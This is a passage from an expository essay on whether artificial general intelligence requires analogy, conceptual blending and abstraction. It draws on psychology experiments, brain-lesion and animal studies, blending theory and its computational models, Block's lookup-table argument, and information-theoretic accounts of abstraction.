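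Before trying the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. He splits up his army, sends a small group down each road, and has them converge on the fortress. Other students read about a general who sends his troops down the same roads to stage a parade for a dictator. The solution is the same, but the problem is much less like the doctor's.

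| What the students received | Number of students | Share who thought of converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story, with a hint that it might help | 47 | 76% |
| The parade story, with the same hint | 45 | 49% |
| Three stories to memorise, including the fortress story, with a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| The same three stories, with no hint | 15 | 20% |

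The last two rows show that the main difficulty was noticing that the story was relevant. The hint did not say which story to use or how, but nearly everyone who got it solved the problem. Without it, three of 15 students did, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of them had noticed the connection. Forgetting does not explain the difference, since both groups remembered about three-quarters of the story. Twelve of the 15 said that using the stories had never occurred to them. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the problem before getting a hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

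Reading the fortress story also led students to suggest about half as many other solutions as students who had read no story. Of those without a story, 28% thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read the fortress story.

A defender of Hofstadter can answer that the experimenters counted only the one analogy they had in mind. People proposed covering the tissue with a lead shield, for example, an idea they may well have borrowed from a dentist's X-ray room. One student said he got the idea of converging rays from an advertisement for a company that repairs expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers at the broken filament from all sides. So the students may have been using analogies, most of them too close to medicine for anyone to notice.

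That answer is consistent with the claim that people constantly use past experience, but not with the claim that they constantly make far analogies, which connect domains that look unlike on the surface. If AGI means matching people, it would be odd to require a system to notice far analogies regularly without prompting, because a system that did so would do better than most of these students.

People can get better at noticing analogies. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that comparing two cases helps children and adults apply what the cases share to new ones.

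### What biologists compare

Students solving puzzles about tumours know little about the disease. To learn what experts do, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories. He explains in *How scientists think* that he recorded their weekly meetings because the scientists often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed.

In 16 meetings he counted 99 analogies, about six per meeting. He counted a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain something or to change an idea. In 40 cases the biologists compared two things in the same organism, often recalling an earlier experiment from their own laboratory. In 57 they compared different organisms, such as the Ebola and herpes viruses. Only two analogies came from outside biology. In one, a scientist compared the technique for copying DNA to a monkey typing Shakespeare, to warn that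 a result might be due to chance.

The biologists used both of these far analogies to explain a point to colleagues. When they needed a new hypothesis, they usually drew an analogy to another organism. For example, someone studying a gene in the malaria parasite might find that clams have a similar gene with a known function, and guess that the malaria gene has the same function.

In 31 of the 57 comparisons between organisms, the biologists found the match by entering their gene's sequence into a computer program, which searched a database for genes with similar sequences. The program compared strings of letters without any understanding of what genes do. It did the part that Gick and Holyoak's students found so hard, and the biologists then drew the conclusion.

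Dunbar infers that far analogies are not an important part of contemporary science, and that historians overrate them because scientists later use them to explain their discoveries. He notes that some historians now doubt whether the solar system played any part in Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atom's structure. If they are right, the solar system analogy, the standard example of structure mapping, explains well how students understand the atom but not how Rutherford discovered its structure.

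His count is good evidence that scientists use analogy often, and that most of their analogies are near ones. It is weaker evidence that far analogies do not matter, because an idea that comes up once in ten years could still change a field, and 16 meetings would probably miss it. Molecular biology may also be unusually suited to near analogies, because all living things are related. The clam gene and the malaria gene may resemble each other because both descend from one ancient gene, but an economist comparing two financial crises can't rely on common descent to make them alike.

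Experts seem to look past surface features more than novices do. In *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, Dunbar and Blanchette found that scientists at these meetings frequently drew on structural similarities, while subjects in many laboratory experiments relied on superficial ones. Knowing a field well may therefore greatly reduce the need for a general talent for analogy.

### Patients who cannot combine relations

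Studies of brain damage give more direct evidence than correlations because they can show what else people lose when they lose one ability. Waltz and colleagues, in *A System for Relational Reasoning in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), compared patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with patients who had damage to the front of the temporal lobes, at the sides. The two groups had similar overall IQs.

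Patients with prefrontal damage and patients with temporal damage were given matrix problems and deduction problems. In a deduction problem, someone might learn that Ann is taller than Beth and that Carl is taller than Ann, and would have to combine the two statements to tell who is tallest. The prefrontal patients did about as well as the others on matrix problems with one relation or none. When they had to combine two relations, they did extremely badly, while the temporal patients performed normally. But the prefrontal patients did better than the temporal patients on tests of general knowledge and memory for events.

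Each group of patients kept roughly what the other had lost. This is hard to reconcile with the continuum that Hofstadter and his colleagues describe, which runs from recognising a colour to recognising irony. If one process did all of this, brain damage should not so neatly spare knowledge of ordinary things in one group and reasoning about relations in the other. Hofstadter and his colleagues could reply that the process is the same but that combining relations puts a greater load on working memory, which depends on the prefrontal cortex.

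Waltz and colleagues suggest that planning, problem-solving and fluid intelligence may all involve combining relations. Patients who cannot combine relations still know and remember a great deal, but they struggle with new problems. Chollet defines general intelligence by the ability to cope with the unforeseen, and under that definition these patients are good evidence that human general intelligence depends on handling several relations at once.

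But the damage may also have harmed other abilities. *Distraction During Relational Reasoning* describes a similar comparison in which patients answered multiple-choice picture analogies. Patients with frontal damage did worst when the options included tempting wrong answers, and improved more than the others when the experimenters removed those answers, so part of their trouble was with ignoring distractions.

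Researchers also disagree about which brain areas matter. Waechter, Goel and colleagues, in *Transitive inference reasoning is impaired by focal lesions in parietal cortex*, tested problems like the one about Ann, Beth and Carl and found impaired reasoning in patients with damage to the parietal cortex, rather than to the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex. By contrast, Atlas of Science's *understanding analogies depend on the integrity of the anterior human prefrontal cortex* summarises a study of 27 patients with frontal lobe damage. For AGI, the location hardly matters compared with whether combining relations is a separate ability or a product of memory and attention. If it is a product of memory and attention, a builder might get it without designing anything for it.

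### Are other animals different in kind?

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind, and not only in degree as Charles Darwin thought. In their view, only humans come close to what Newell called a physical symbol system, which builds structures out of symbols and can put any suitable thing into any role. An animal may learn that one particular chimpanzee outranks another, but according to Penn and colleagues it cannot think about the relation of outranking, or see that a general outranks a captain in the same way.

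In *Have humans lost their analogical edge*, Holyoak (2025) thinks that humans are the only living species that can see that blindness relates to sight much as poverty relates to wealth, or that the plot of *The Lion King* resembles that of *Hamlet*. Children begin to make analogies at about three. In one of his experiments, children heard about a genie who rolled up a magic carpet and sent his jewels through it into a distant bottle. They then had to move balls into a bowl they could not reach, using objects that included a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old rolled up the paper without a hint, and nearly all of the children aged ten to twelve did so, at least when given a hint.

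The usual test for animals is much simpler. The animal sees a pair of shapes, such as two identical squares, and chooses between a pair of identical circles and a pair made up of a star and a cross. It gets a reward for choosing the circles, which resemble the squares only in being identical to each other. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons learned to do this after thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova, Edward Wasserman and colleagues reported that two hooded crows that had learned to match single cards by colour, shape and number could do it without any training on such pairs. Decades earlier, David Premack's chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned to use plastic tokens as words, seemed to understand that a key is to a lock as a can opener is to a can.

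Penn and colleagues argued that an animal can pass tests with identical and different pairs by noticing how varied each picture is and choosing the one that is equally varied, without any idea of two things standing in a relation. But the amount of variety in a picture is a rather abstract property, since squares and circles can share it. So if this explanation is right, the baboons and crows were still forming abstractions, but lacked the ability to reason about who or what fills each role. Sarah's judgement about the can opener is harder to explain this way, but it comes from one animal with an unusual education.

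Education may be an important part of the difference between humans and animals. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, replied that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and that animals might get further if they had them too. The crows' success after learning simpler kinds of matching fits this suggestion. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, accepted that animals do not handle relations as people do, but asked whether the difference comes from external symbol systems, such as writing and mathematical notation. Another reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), argued that the gap looks so wide partly because all our closest relatives are extinct, and that it is too early to attribute all of it to one trait.

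This last objection limits what the comparison can show about intelligence in general. Humans differ from chimpanzees in reasoning about relations, but also in language, culture and brain size, and they are the only living species with this combination of traits. Holyoak himself regards analogy, language and understanding other minds as abilities that support one another. No species has, for example, human language without a grasp of relations, so the comparison cannot show how far a mind could get without analogy.

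If Lupyan is right, people owe much of their skill with relations to symbols they learn from others, not to a mechanism present from birth. A machine might learn the skill from the same symbols, so designers might not have to build analogy in. Holyoak puts more weight on biology but allows for something similar. He observes that human writing is full of analogies and metaphors, so a program that learns to predict it accurately probably has to pick up their structure. He doubts, though, that such a program would ever have begun to think analogically without people's writing to learn from.

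## What does conceptual blending add to analogy?

An analogy consists of two situations and a set of correspondences between them. Conceptual blending also merges the two situations into one imagined scene, where something may happen that happened in neither. Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who developed the theory in the 1990s, think people do this constantly and mostly without noticing. If they are right, a machine that could only make analogies would lack something that human thought depends on.

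### The monk who meets himself

The theory's best-known example is a riddle, which Gómez-Ramírez and Turner (2026) work through in detail in *Formal Conceptual Blending as a Fundamental Tool for Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*. A Buddhist monk starts up a mountain path at dawn and reaches the top at sunset. He stays there overnight, then starts down the same path at dawn and reaches the bottom at sunset. He may walk at any speed and rest whenever he likes. Is there a spot on the path where he is at the same time of day on both trips?

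There is such a spot, and an easy way to see it is to imagine both trips on the same day, with one monk starting at the bottom and another at the top, both at dawn. They are on the same path, so they must meet, and the spot is where they meet.

*Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003) explains such solutions in terms of mental spaces, small packets of ideas that people put together as they think and talk. A simple blend has four spaces. Two input spaces hold the ideas to blend, a generic space holds the abstract structure that both inputs share, and a blended space holds the new scene.

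| | Input: the climb | Input: the descent | Generic space | Blended space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who walks | The monk | The monk | A monk | Two monks |
| Where | The path | The path | A mountain path | One path |
| Which way | Up | Down | From one end to the other | One up, one down |
| When | Dawn to sunset, first day | Dawn to sunset, next day | Dawn to sunset | Dawn to sunset on a single day |
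| Meeting | None | None | None | Somewhere on the path |

The solver carries only some elements of the inputs into the blend, a process Fauconnier and Turner call selective projection. She leaves out the dates, the weather and the fact that the monk cannot be in two places at once.

She then develops the blend in three ways. Composition puts elements of both inputs together, which gives her two monks on the path at once. Completion fills in a familiar pattern from memory, here two people walking towards each other. In elaboration, she imagines the scene running forward, and the monks meet. She carries this result back to the inputs and concludes that the real monk, walking alone, was at the meeting point at the same hour on both days.

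Another of their examples depends more on completion. In 1993 a sailing magazine reported that a catamaran bound from San Francisco to Boston was barely keeping a 4.5-day lead over "the ghost of the clipper Northern Light", which had sailed the route in 1853. Once readers picture both boats on the same sea, they recognise a race, although neither crew was racing the other. They can then work out which boat was faster and imagine how the catamaran's crew felt.

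### How a blend differs from an analogy

Gentner's structure mapping, applied to the riddle, would pair monk with monk, path with path and dawn with dawn. The shared relations would be those in the generic space, where a monk walks a path from end to end between dawn and sunset. The next step would be to copy missing facts from one trip to the other, but this could never produce a meeting because neither trip contains one.

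The matching also doesn't determine what to merge. The solver matches the two paths with each other and the two monks with each other, but she merges only the paths. If she merged the monks too, one man would be walking up and down at the same time, and there would be no meeting.

An analogy leads to a guess about one of the two situations it compares, such as how an electron moves. A blend can instead create a scene that nobody believes is real. The monk never met himself, but imagining that he did leads to a true conclusion about what he really did.

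Fauconnier and Turner distinguish blends by how much organisation each input contributes. In the riddle, all the spaces share the same organisation, a walk along a path. When a commentator describes an election as a horse race, with candidates pulling ahead or falling at a hurdle, only the horse race supplies the organisation. Fauconnier and Turner call this single-scope blending, and it is the closest to ordinary analogy because it imposes familiar structure from one domain on another.

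In double-scope blending, both inputs help organise the blend, even where they clash. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) describes a task that requires such blends, for example a "liquid franchise" that allocates votes the way a bank allocates credit. Fauconnier and Turner regard double-scope blending as a powerful source of human creativity.

Fauconnier and Turner place analogies, metaphors and counterfactuals on a single continuum of blends. Hofstadter instead gives the central role to analogy, so the two theories disagree about which operation is most basic to thought. A sceptic could reject both and say that "blending" is just a name for several processes working together. Falkenhainer's program Phineas, for example, made an analogy and then ran a simulation. The monk riddle might similarly need only a match, a choice of what to merge, and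 a simulation.

Turner (2013), in *Challenges to Blending Theory*, answers that science looks for patterns shared by things that seem different, and that having separate words for metaphor and counterfactual does not show that the mind uses separate processes for them. That is true, but a pattern shared by metaphors and counterfactuals does not show that one process produces both.

### Is blending indispensable to human thought?

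Gómez-Ramírez and Turner call blending "indispensable for all human cognition". One argument for this is Fauconnier and Turner's comparison of "dolphin-safe" tuna, which is caught without harming dolphins, with "shark-safe" swimming, where sharks won't harm the swimmer. The phrases have the same grammar, but the dolphin is a possible victim and the shark is a possible attacker. "Dolphin-safe diving" could even mean diving under the protection of dolphins. They argue that in each case the reader imagines someone coming to harm, contrasts this with the real situation, and understands "safe" as expressing that contrast.

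Even "red pencil" can mean a pencil painted red on the outside, one that writes in red, or one for recording what the team in red does. Such examples are good evidence that people cannot get meanings from words and grammar alone and have to build a scenario from what they know, but weaker evidence that they build it by blending. A reader who knows that fishing nets kill dolphins might infer the meaning of "dolphin-safe" from that fact, without merging any scenes.

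The mathematical argument concerns Gerolamo Saccheri, who tried in the early eighteenth century to prove Euclid's parallel axiom, which implies that only one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line. He considered a four-sided figure with two equal sides at right angles to its base. Euclid's other axioms are enough to prove that the two upper angles are equal, but proving that they are right angles requires the parallel axiom. Saccheri supposed that they were acute, hoping to derive a contradiction.

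Gómez-Ramírez and Turner describe Saccheri's figure as a blend of two ordinary ones. The right angles at the base come from one figure and the acute angles at the top from another, and no Euclidean figure has both. Saccheri never found a contradiction, but he did find theorems of what mathematicians now call hyperbolic geometry, in which infinitely many lines through a point outside a given line never meet that line.

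Blending describes this discovery better than analogy does, since Saccheri was not trying to learn about one figure from its likeness to another. But a logician could say more simply that he denied an axiom and deduced the consequences. Even with the blend, Saccheri did not understand what he had found. He rejected his theorems because they conflicted with common sense, and the credit went to Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky, who recognised that the new geometry was consistent.

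The monk riddle can also be solved without imagining a second monk. Let u(t) be the monk's distance from the bottom at time t on the way up, and d(t) his distance from the bottom at the same time of day on the way down. At dawn u(t) − d(t) is negative, because he is at the bottom on the day he goes up and at the top on the day he goes down. At sunset it is positive. His position changes continuously, so the difference must be zero at some time in between, when he is at the same spot on both days.

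A defender of blending can reply that subtracting d(t) from u(t) already puts two different days on one clock. For Gómez-Ramírez and Turner, the everyday idea of a day that repeats is a blend, because no actual day recurs. But if this counts as blending, even an alarm clock that rings at seven every morning relies on a blend. Blending then becomes as hard to avoid as analogy is for Hofstadter, and the claim that an AGI needs it becomes as uninformative.

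Turner (2004), in *The Origin of Selkies*, also uses blending to explain why only humans have language, art, science and mathematics. He hypothesizes that other species have long had a basic form of blending, and that an advanced form sets humans apart. This hypothesis faces the same difficulty as Holyoak's claim about relations, since humans differ from other animals in many ways at once.

### Can any result refute the theory?

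Gómez-Ramírez and Turner's simplest example is the sentence "If I were a stockbroker, like my brother-in-law", spoken by someone who would hate to get up at five when the market opens. In the blend, the speaker has his brother-in-law's job but keeps his own dislike of early mornings, so he is miserable. If he had said he would be happy, the theory would have explained that too, by a different choice of what to project into the blend. Gómez-Ramírez and Turner say that people in a conversation largely make this choice themselves.

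Critics have complained that such a theory can explain any result after the fact but predicts little. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs called for testable claims in *Making good psychology out of blending theory* (2001), and Jabłońska-Hood, who defends the theory, reports that many critics find it underspecified and too broad. Its terms are loose enough that people use them differently. Fauconnier and Turner use "composition", "completion" and "elaboration" to name three ways a single blend develops, whereas *The Way We Prompt* (2025), which applies the theory to prompting language models, treats them as three types of blend.

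Fauconnier and Turner's main defence is that blending obeys principles that limit which blends people make. They include the following.

- **Topology:** relations in the blend should match useful relations in the inputs.
- **Integration:** the blend should form a single scene that a person can manipulate as a unit.
- **Web:** changing something in the blend should keep its connections to the inputs intact.
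- **Unpacking:** someone who meets only the blend should be able to reconstruct where it came from.

These principles do rule out some blends. A scene with a house on one side and a boat on the other is badly integrated, and a houseboat that nobody could recognise as partly a house would be hard to unpack. However, most of the principles begin with "other things being equal", and Fauconnier and Turner say that they often compete. If people like a strange blend, one can therefore say that integration outweighed topology, and if they dislike it, that integration should not have. Predicting which blends people will prefer would require fixing the weight of each principle in advance.

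Turner replied in 2013 that the evidence comes from finding patterns in one set of examples, such as grammatical constructions, and checking whether they hold in new ones. For instance, a researcher could predict that people will take "otter-safe paint" to mean paint that is harmless to otters, and then ask them. The prediction could fail, but someone who thinks that people interpret new phrases by analogy with "dolphin-safe" would predict the same thing, so a test of blending needs cases where the two accounts lead to different predictions.

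Turner also concedes that the theory is incomplete and is a framework for research. A framework can be useful without being refutable if it leads people to good questions. But the claim that nobody can think without blending is empirical, so it needs support from tests it could have failed.

### How programs blend

Turning the theory into a program forces people to make it more precise. *A computational framework for conceptual blending* (Eppe, Maclean and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that takes two concepts written in a formal language and searches for blends of them. With a house and a boat, it works roughly as follows.

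1. The descriptions state that a resident lives in a house, which stands on land, and that a passenger rides in a boat, which floats on water. Simply adding them together fails, because an object cannot be on land and on water at the same time.
2. The program looks for what the descriptions share by renaming and removing parts. It can rename "passenger" as "resident", for example, or remove the statement that the house is on land. When the two descriptions become identical, it has found the generic space, which here contains a person inside an object that could be anywhere.
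3. It goes back to the partly weakened descriptions and combines them. A house with a resident but no location fits together with a boat on water but no passenger, and the result is a houseboat.
4. A theorem prover checks whether the combination is consistent. The program tries the least weakened versions first, to keep as much of the inputs as possible.
5. It scores the results with measures based on Fauconnier and Turner's principles.

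Once the program has fixed two weakened descriptions and what they share, a standard construction from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, gives exactly one way to combine them. The blend therefore depends on what the program weakens. A different choice gives a boathouse, in which the boat is the resident, and another gives a ship that carries houses, which Eppe and colleagues consider a poor blend. Schorlemmer and Plaza, in *A Uniform Model of Computational Conceptual Blending*, later generalised the approach so that it does not depend on a particular language for describing concepts.

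Eppe and colleagues note that the original principles are vague and were never meant as rigid rules, so they had to reinterpret them to score blends numerically. Critics should welcome this, because the program's rankings can be compared with people's and found wrong. As a proof of concept, they had the program produce blends in mathematics and music and reproduce some from the literature. These tests show that the procedure works on suitable descriptions, but not that people blend in this way.

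Their program also had to be given its background knowledge. This matters because Fauconnier and Turner attribute the creative power of blending to completion and elaboration, which draw on whatever a person knows. A program given only a few statements about boats cannot work out that a houseboat's owner can move to another town without packing.

Language models have far more background knowledge. Ge and Parikh (2021), in *Visual Conceptual Blending with Large-scale Language and Vision Models*, asked one to complete sentences such as "the moon is like a ..." and used the answers to write descriptions for an image generator. They then asked people to compare the images, using questions based on the principles. To test unpacking, they asked people which image made each object easier to recognise. To test integration, they asked which image blended the objects better.

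*PopBlends* (Wang, Petridis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that used GPT-3 to help people combine products with scenes from popular culture. Given *Star Wars* and shampoo, the system could connect them through dirt and suggest the scene in which Luke Skywalker cleans the robot R2-D2. People found twice as many blends with the system as without it, and reported half the mental effort.

*Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* reports that by 2025 the best models that handle both images and text understood 666 visual blends made by artists better than the average person did, though worse than experts. These models had no dedicated blending mechanism, which counts against the claim that designers must build one in. But the models made more creative images when the researchers led them through identifying the inputs, finding what they shared and drawing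 out a new meaning. So blending theory may be useful for guiding models even if they don't need a dedicated mechanism.

### Turner's proposals for AI

*Evaluating Creative Generative AI with Conceptual Blending* (Xi, Cheng and colleagues, including Turner, 2026), a poster for a workshop at the language-technology conference ACL, applies the theory directly to AI. It defines creativity as integrating distinct domains so that new meaning emerges. On this definition, a system that cannot blend cannot be creative, so blending is necessary for general intelligence if general intelligence includes creativity.

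The poster proposes taking inputs from FrameNet, a database of more than a thousand typical situations and the roles in them, and scoring the resulting blends on six criteria, including clarity, coherence and whether the meaning is new. It gives no scores and leaves the question of whether different judges would agree to future work.

People may disagree about whether a blend is novel. One sample blend of emotion and kinship describes emotion as "worth investing in, but easily squandered". Xi and colleagues credit the blend with adding the idea of investment, which is in neither input. But English speakers often talk about investing in a relationship, so the system may have reused a common phrase.

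Gómez-Ramírez and Turner (July 2026) go further and propose training language models to blend. They first define blending for mathematical theories, each consisting of a logic, a set of symbols, some axioms and all the structures in which the axioms hold. A theory counts as a blend of two others if it meets six conditions, which correspond to parts of the original account of blending. Among other things, the two input theories must share a generic theory, carrying that generic theory into the blend through either input must give the same result, and it must be possible to recover the inputs from the blend.

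A blend counts as having new meaning if at least one structure satisfies it without satisfying any of the theories it came from. Taken literally, this condition is easy to meet. A theory of ordering combined with a theory of addition describes structures with both an order and a sum, which neither theory describes alone, even if nothing interesting follows. Gómez-Ramírez and Turner stress that they are not modelling how the mind blends, and they doubt that mathematics yet has the tools to do so. The definition therefore cannot settle whether human blending works as the theory says.

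Their training proposal adds a penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

L = L_task + λ L_blend, where L_blend = Σ d(B(hₜ₊₁), T(B(hₜ), Δₜ))

Here hₜ is the model's internal state at step t of an argument, and B extracts from it the concepts in use and the links between them. T computes what that structure should become after a legitimate step Δₜ, and d measures how far the model's next state is from that result. λ sets the weight of this distance, and the suggested value is high for checking proofs and lower for exploring conjectures.

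One version of d is the share of concepts and links that the two structures do not have in common. Suppose the expected structure has four concepts joined by four links, and the model leaves out one concept and its two links. The two structures then share five of the eight parts, so d is 3/8.

Gómez-Ramírez and Turner illustrate this with the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof supposes that the root equals a fraction p/q in lowest terms, and derives p² = 2q². They describe the starting point as a blend of real quantities with fractions in lowest terms. The penalty would rise if the model's later steps ignored the assumption that p and q have no common factor. But ignoring an assumption is a mistake in any kind of reasoning, so the penalty would seem just as sensible without the idea of blending.

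They also concede that blending is only one of several mechanisms behind mathematical creativity. Gómez-Ramírez's list has about twenty. They cite a 2025 preprint of his as evidence that language models need the training. In it, models failed to sustain long arguments that require new intermediate concepts. Models have since solved research problems that had been open for decades, so that weakness is at least much smaller now.

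Gómez-Ramírez and Turner have not yet trained a model this way. Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the blending penalty and one with an equally detailed penalty for dropped assumptions that doesn't use blends. If the blending copy did no better, mathematicians might still find blending a good description of their own thinking, but there would be little reason to train machines to do it.

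## Must every general agent form abstractions, whatever it is built from?

Apes, children and patients with brain damage all have evolved brains, so studying them cannot establish what a machine would need. An argument that covers machines has to start from something every general system would share. One candidate is finite memory. Any system can encounter far more situations than it could store, so it has to treat many of them alike.

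### Why no table of answers is big enough

The grids in ARC puzzles can be up to 30 squares wide and 30 high, and each square has one of ten colours. A full-sized grid has 900 squares, so there are 10^900 possible full-sized grids. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even a machine that could store the answer for one grid in each atom would have answers for only one grid in 10^820.

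A single grid takes only about 3,000 bits to store, but the machine would run out of room if it needed a separate entry for each grid. It therefore needs rules that apply to many grids at once. The rule "Change every red square to blue" is six words long and works on all 10^900 grids because it ignores everything except where the red squares are, which is a very modest kind of conceptual abstraction.

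A machine that stored only the grids it had met, and gave each new grid the answer to the most similar old one, would still have to form abstractions in choosing what to count as similar. Suppose it counts matching squares. Moving a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, each one square wide, one square to the right changes every square, so two pictures that look the same to a person would have no matches. A better measure would ignore position in this puzzle and perhaps colour in the next one.

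The argument also depends on the world having patterns. If someone had picked the right answer for each grid by rolling dice, no rule would be shorter than the complete table, and neither a machine nor a person could do better than chance on a new grid. So if a finite system succeeds in a huge range of situations it has never met, it does so by exploiting patterns.

### Block's machine

Ned Block's lookup table seems to be a counterexample. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers listing every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one of them always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences typed so far, and so on.

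The machine would give sensible answers to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it. Block compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block estimates that if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the machine's list would need 10^1500 entries. He argues that the list's size does not matter because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a merely conceivable machine can refute such a claim.

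Given this reply, the example doesn't count against the claim that abstraction is necessary in function. That claim is about systems that could exist, and Block's machine could exist only in a universe with unlimited storage. Block speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would let a tape of any length fit inside a head, but no known technology comes close to using matter this way.

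Block also suggests ways to shrink the list. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, or arrange the entries as a branching tree, so that conversations with the same opening share one copy of it. He concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion. This sharing is a small step towards abstraction, but it works only for identical openings, so two judges who ask the same question in different words end up on different branches.

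Some AI researchers reply that an intelligent system must produce sensible responses without an explosion in the amount of searching. Legg and Hutter mention a similar proposal by David Dowe, who would require a machine taking a conversation test to have a compressed representation of the subject. Block points out that adding such a condition concedes his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system. He also notes that human brains may only postpone the explosion too, so a strict ban on it might disqualify people.

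### How a shared procedure saves space

One can measure how much an abstraction saves by its effect on description length, the number of bits needed to write down data or a solution in a given language. Suppose a system has to solve ten tasks, each with a separate 200-bit program, for a total of 2,000 bits. If every program contains the same 120-bit procedure, such as one that finds the largest object in a picture, the system can store that procedure once and call it by a 10-bit name. Each task then takes its own 80 bits plus 10 for the call, so all ten take 120 + 10 × 90 = 1,020 bits.

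| Number of tasks | Each written out in full | Procedure stored once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bits | 210 bits |
| 2 | 400 bits | 300 bits |
| 3 | 600 bits | 390 bits |
| 10 | 2,000 bits | 1,020 bits |

With a single task, the procedure is slightly wasteful because the system has to name it but never reuses it, so the saving begins only with the second task.

A system that has the procedure can also learn faster. An eleventh task of the same kind needs only 90 new bits instead of 200, so a learner that finds programs by trying out possibilities has 2^90 candidates to search rather than 2^200. This connects description length to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, since a learner with the right abstractions needs less experience to pick out the right answer. It also raises the question of how a system adds a new procedure to its vocabulary.

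Two tasks are enough for a shared procedure to shorten the description, so comparing two cases can help. Noticing that two solved problems share a procedure is an analogy of the kind Dedre Gentner describes. But a system could also get the procedure from a teacher, or learn it gradually from millions of examples without comparing any two of them. Description length is therefore a better argument for abstraction than for analogy.

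*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program built on this principle without a neural network. AlexNot evolves short programs that explain the examples in an ARC puzzle, using pattern detectors based on ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting. It solved 13.33% of tasks on the public test set of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, with about 30 seconds of CPU time and a cost of $0.000035 per task.

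Large neural models now score far higher than AlexNot, so its results are not evidence that searching for short programs is the best method. They do show that the search can solve some unfamiliar problems at almost no cost. A related version recovered known equations in physics and the life sciences from sparse, noisy measurements. However, people supplied the pattern detectors, so AlexNot did not have to discover its most basic abstractions.

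### When details cost more than they are worth

Memory is only one limit. An agent also has to process information before it acts, and this takes time and energy. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, investigate whether abstraction is a consequence of such limits. Their approach builds on Genewein and Braun (2013), who borrowed from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much detail one can discard when compressing a signal. In its simplest form, the agent chooses its behaviour to maximise

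E[U] − (1/β) · I(W; A)

E[U] is the average usefulness of the agent's actions. I(W; A) is the information, in bits, that the state of the world W and the action A share, so it is high when the agent responds differently to every situation. A larger β means a smaller penalty for processing information, and when β is very large the penalty is almost zero.

A hypothetical squirrel is equally likely to meet a hawk, an eagle, a fox or a coyote. The ideal escape from each is slightly different and is worth 10 points. Hiding under a bush works nearly as well against either bird, and climbing a tree works nearly as well against either ground animal, so these responses are worth 9 points. Freezing is a poor response to all four and is worth 5. Telling all four animals apart takes two bits of information, while telling birds from ground animals takes one.

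| Squirrel's policy | Score if a bit costs 0.5 points | Score if a bit costs 2 points | Score if a bit costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different escape for each animal | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| One escape for birds, one for ground animals | 8.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Always freeze | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When using information takes little effort, the squirrel should tell all four animals apart. When it takes moderate effort, the squirrel does best with two categories, "danger from above" and "danger on the ground", without being told to form any. When it takes a great deal of effort, the squirrel should ignore the differences. Genewein and colleagues show in simulations that an agent's abstractions and its hierarchy of decisions depend on how much effort it takes to use information. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (2017) extends the approach to sequences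 of decisions, in which each action affects the next situation.

People seem to follow this principle only roughly. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes an experiment in which people placed a stimulus on a scale and chose how fine the scale should be. The experimenters made the task harder by blurring the stimuli and limiting the time. People reached about 70% of the efficiency the theory allows and processed more information than they needed. This only weakly supports the theory as a description of people, but the mathematical result about ideal agents does not depend on how people behave.

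The result assumes that the agent can process only a limited amount of information. Without that limit, the best agent would treat every situation individually, so abstraction in this account is a consequence of limits, not of intelligence itself. Whether this matters depends on how intelligence is defined. Legg and Hutter quote the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines it as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, which implies that an agent without limits would have no use for intelligence.

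Legg and Hutter consider such conditions superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limits are unavoidable, the definition needn't mention them, and that if someone invented an unimaginably powerful computer, it would be odd to deny that a machine running on it was intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The dispute doesn't affect what an actual AGI needs, since every machine that people can build will have limits.

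### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough variety of goals must have learned a model of its world, even if nobody designed it to. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed instead that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them internally.

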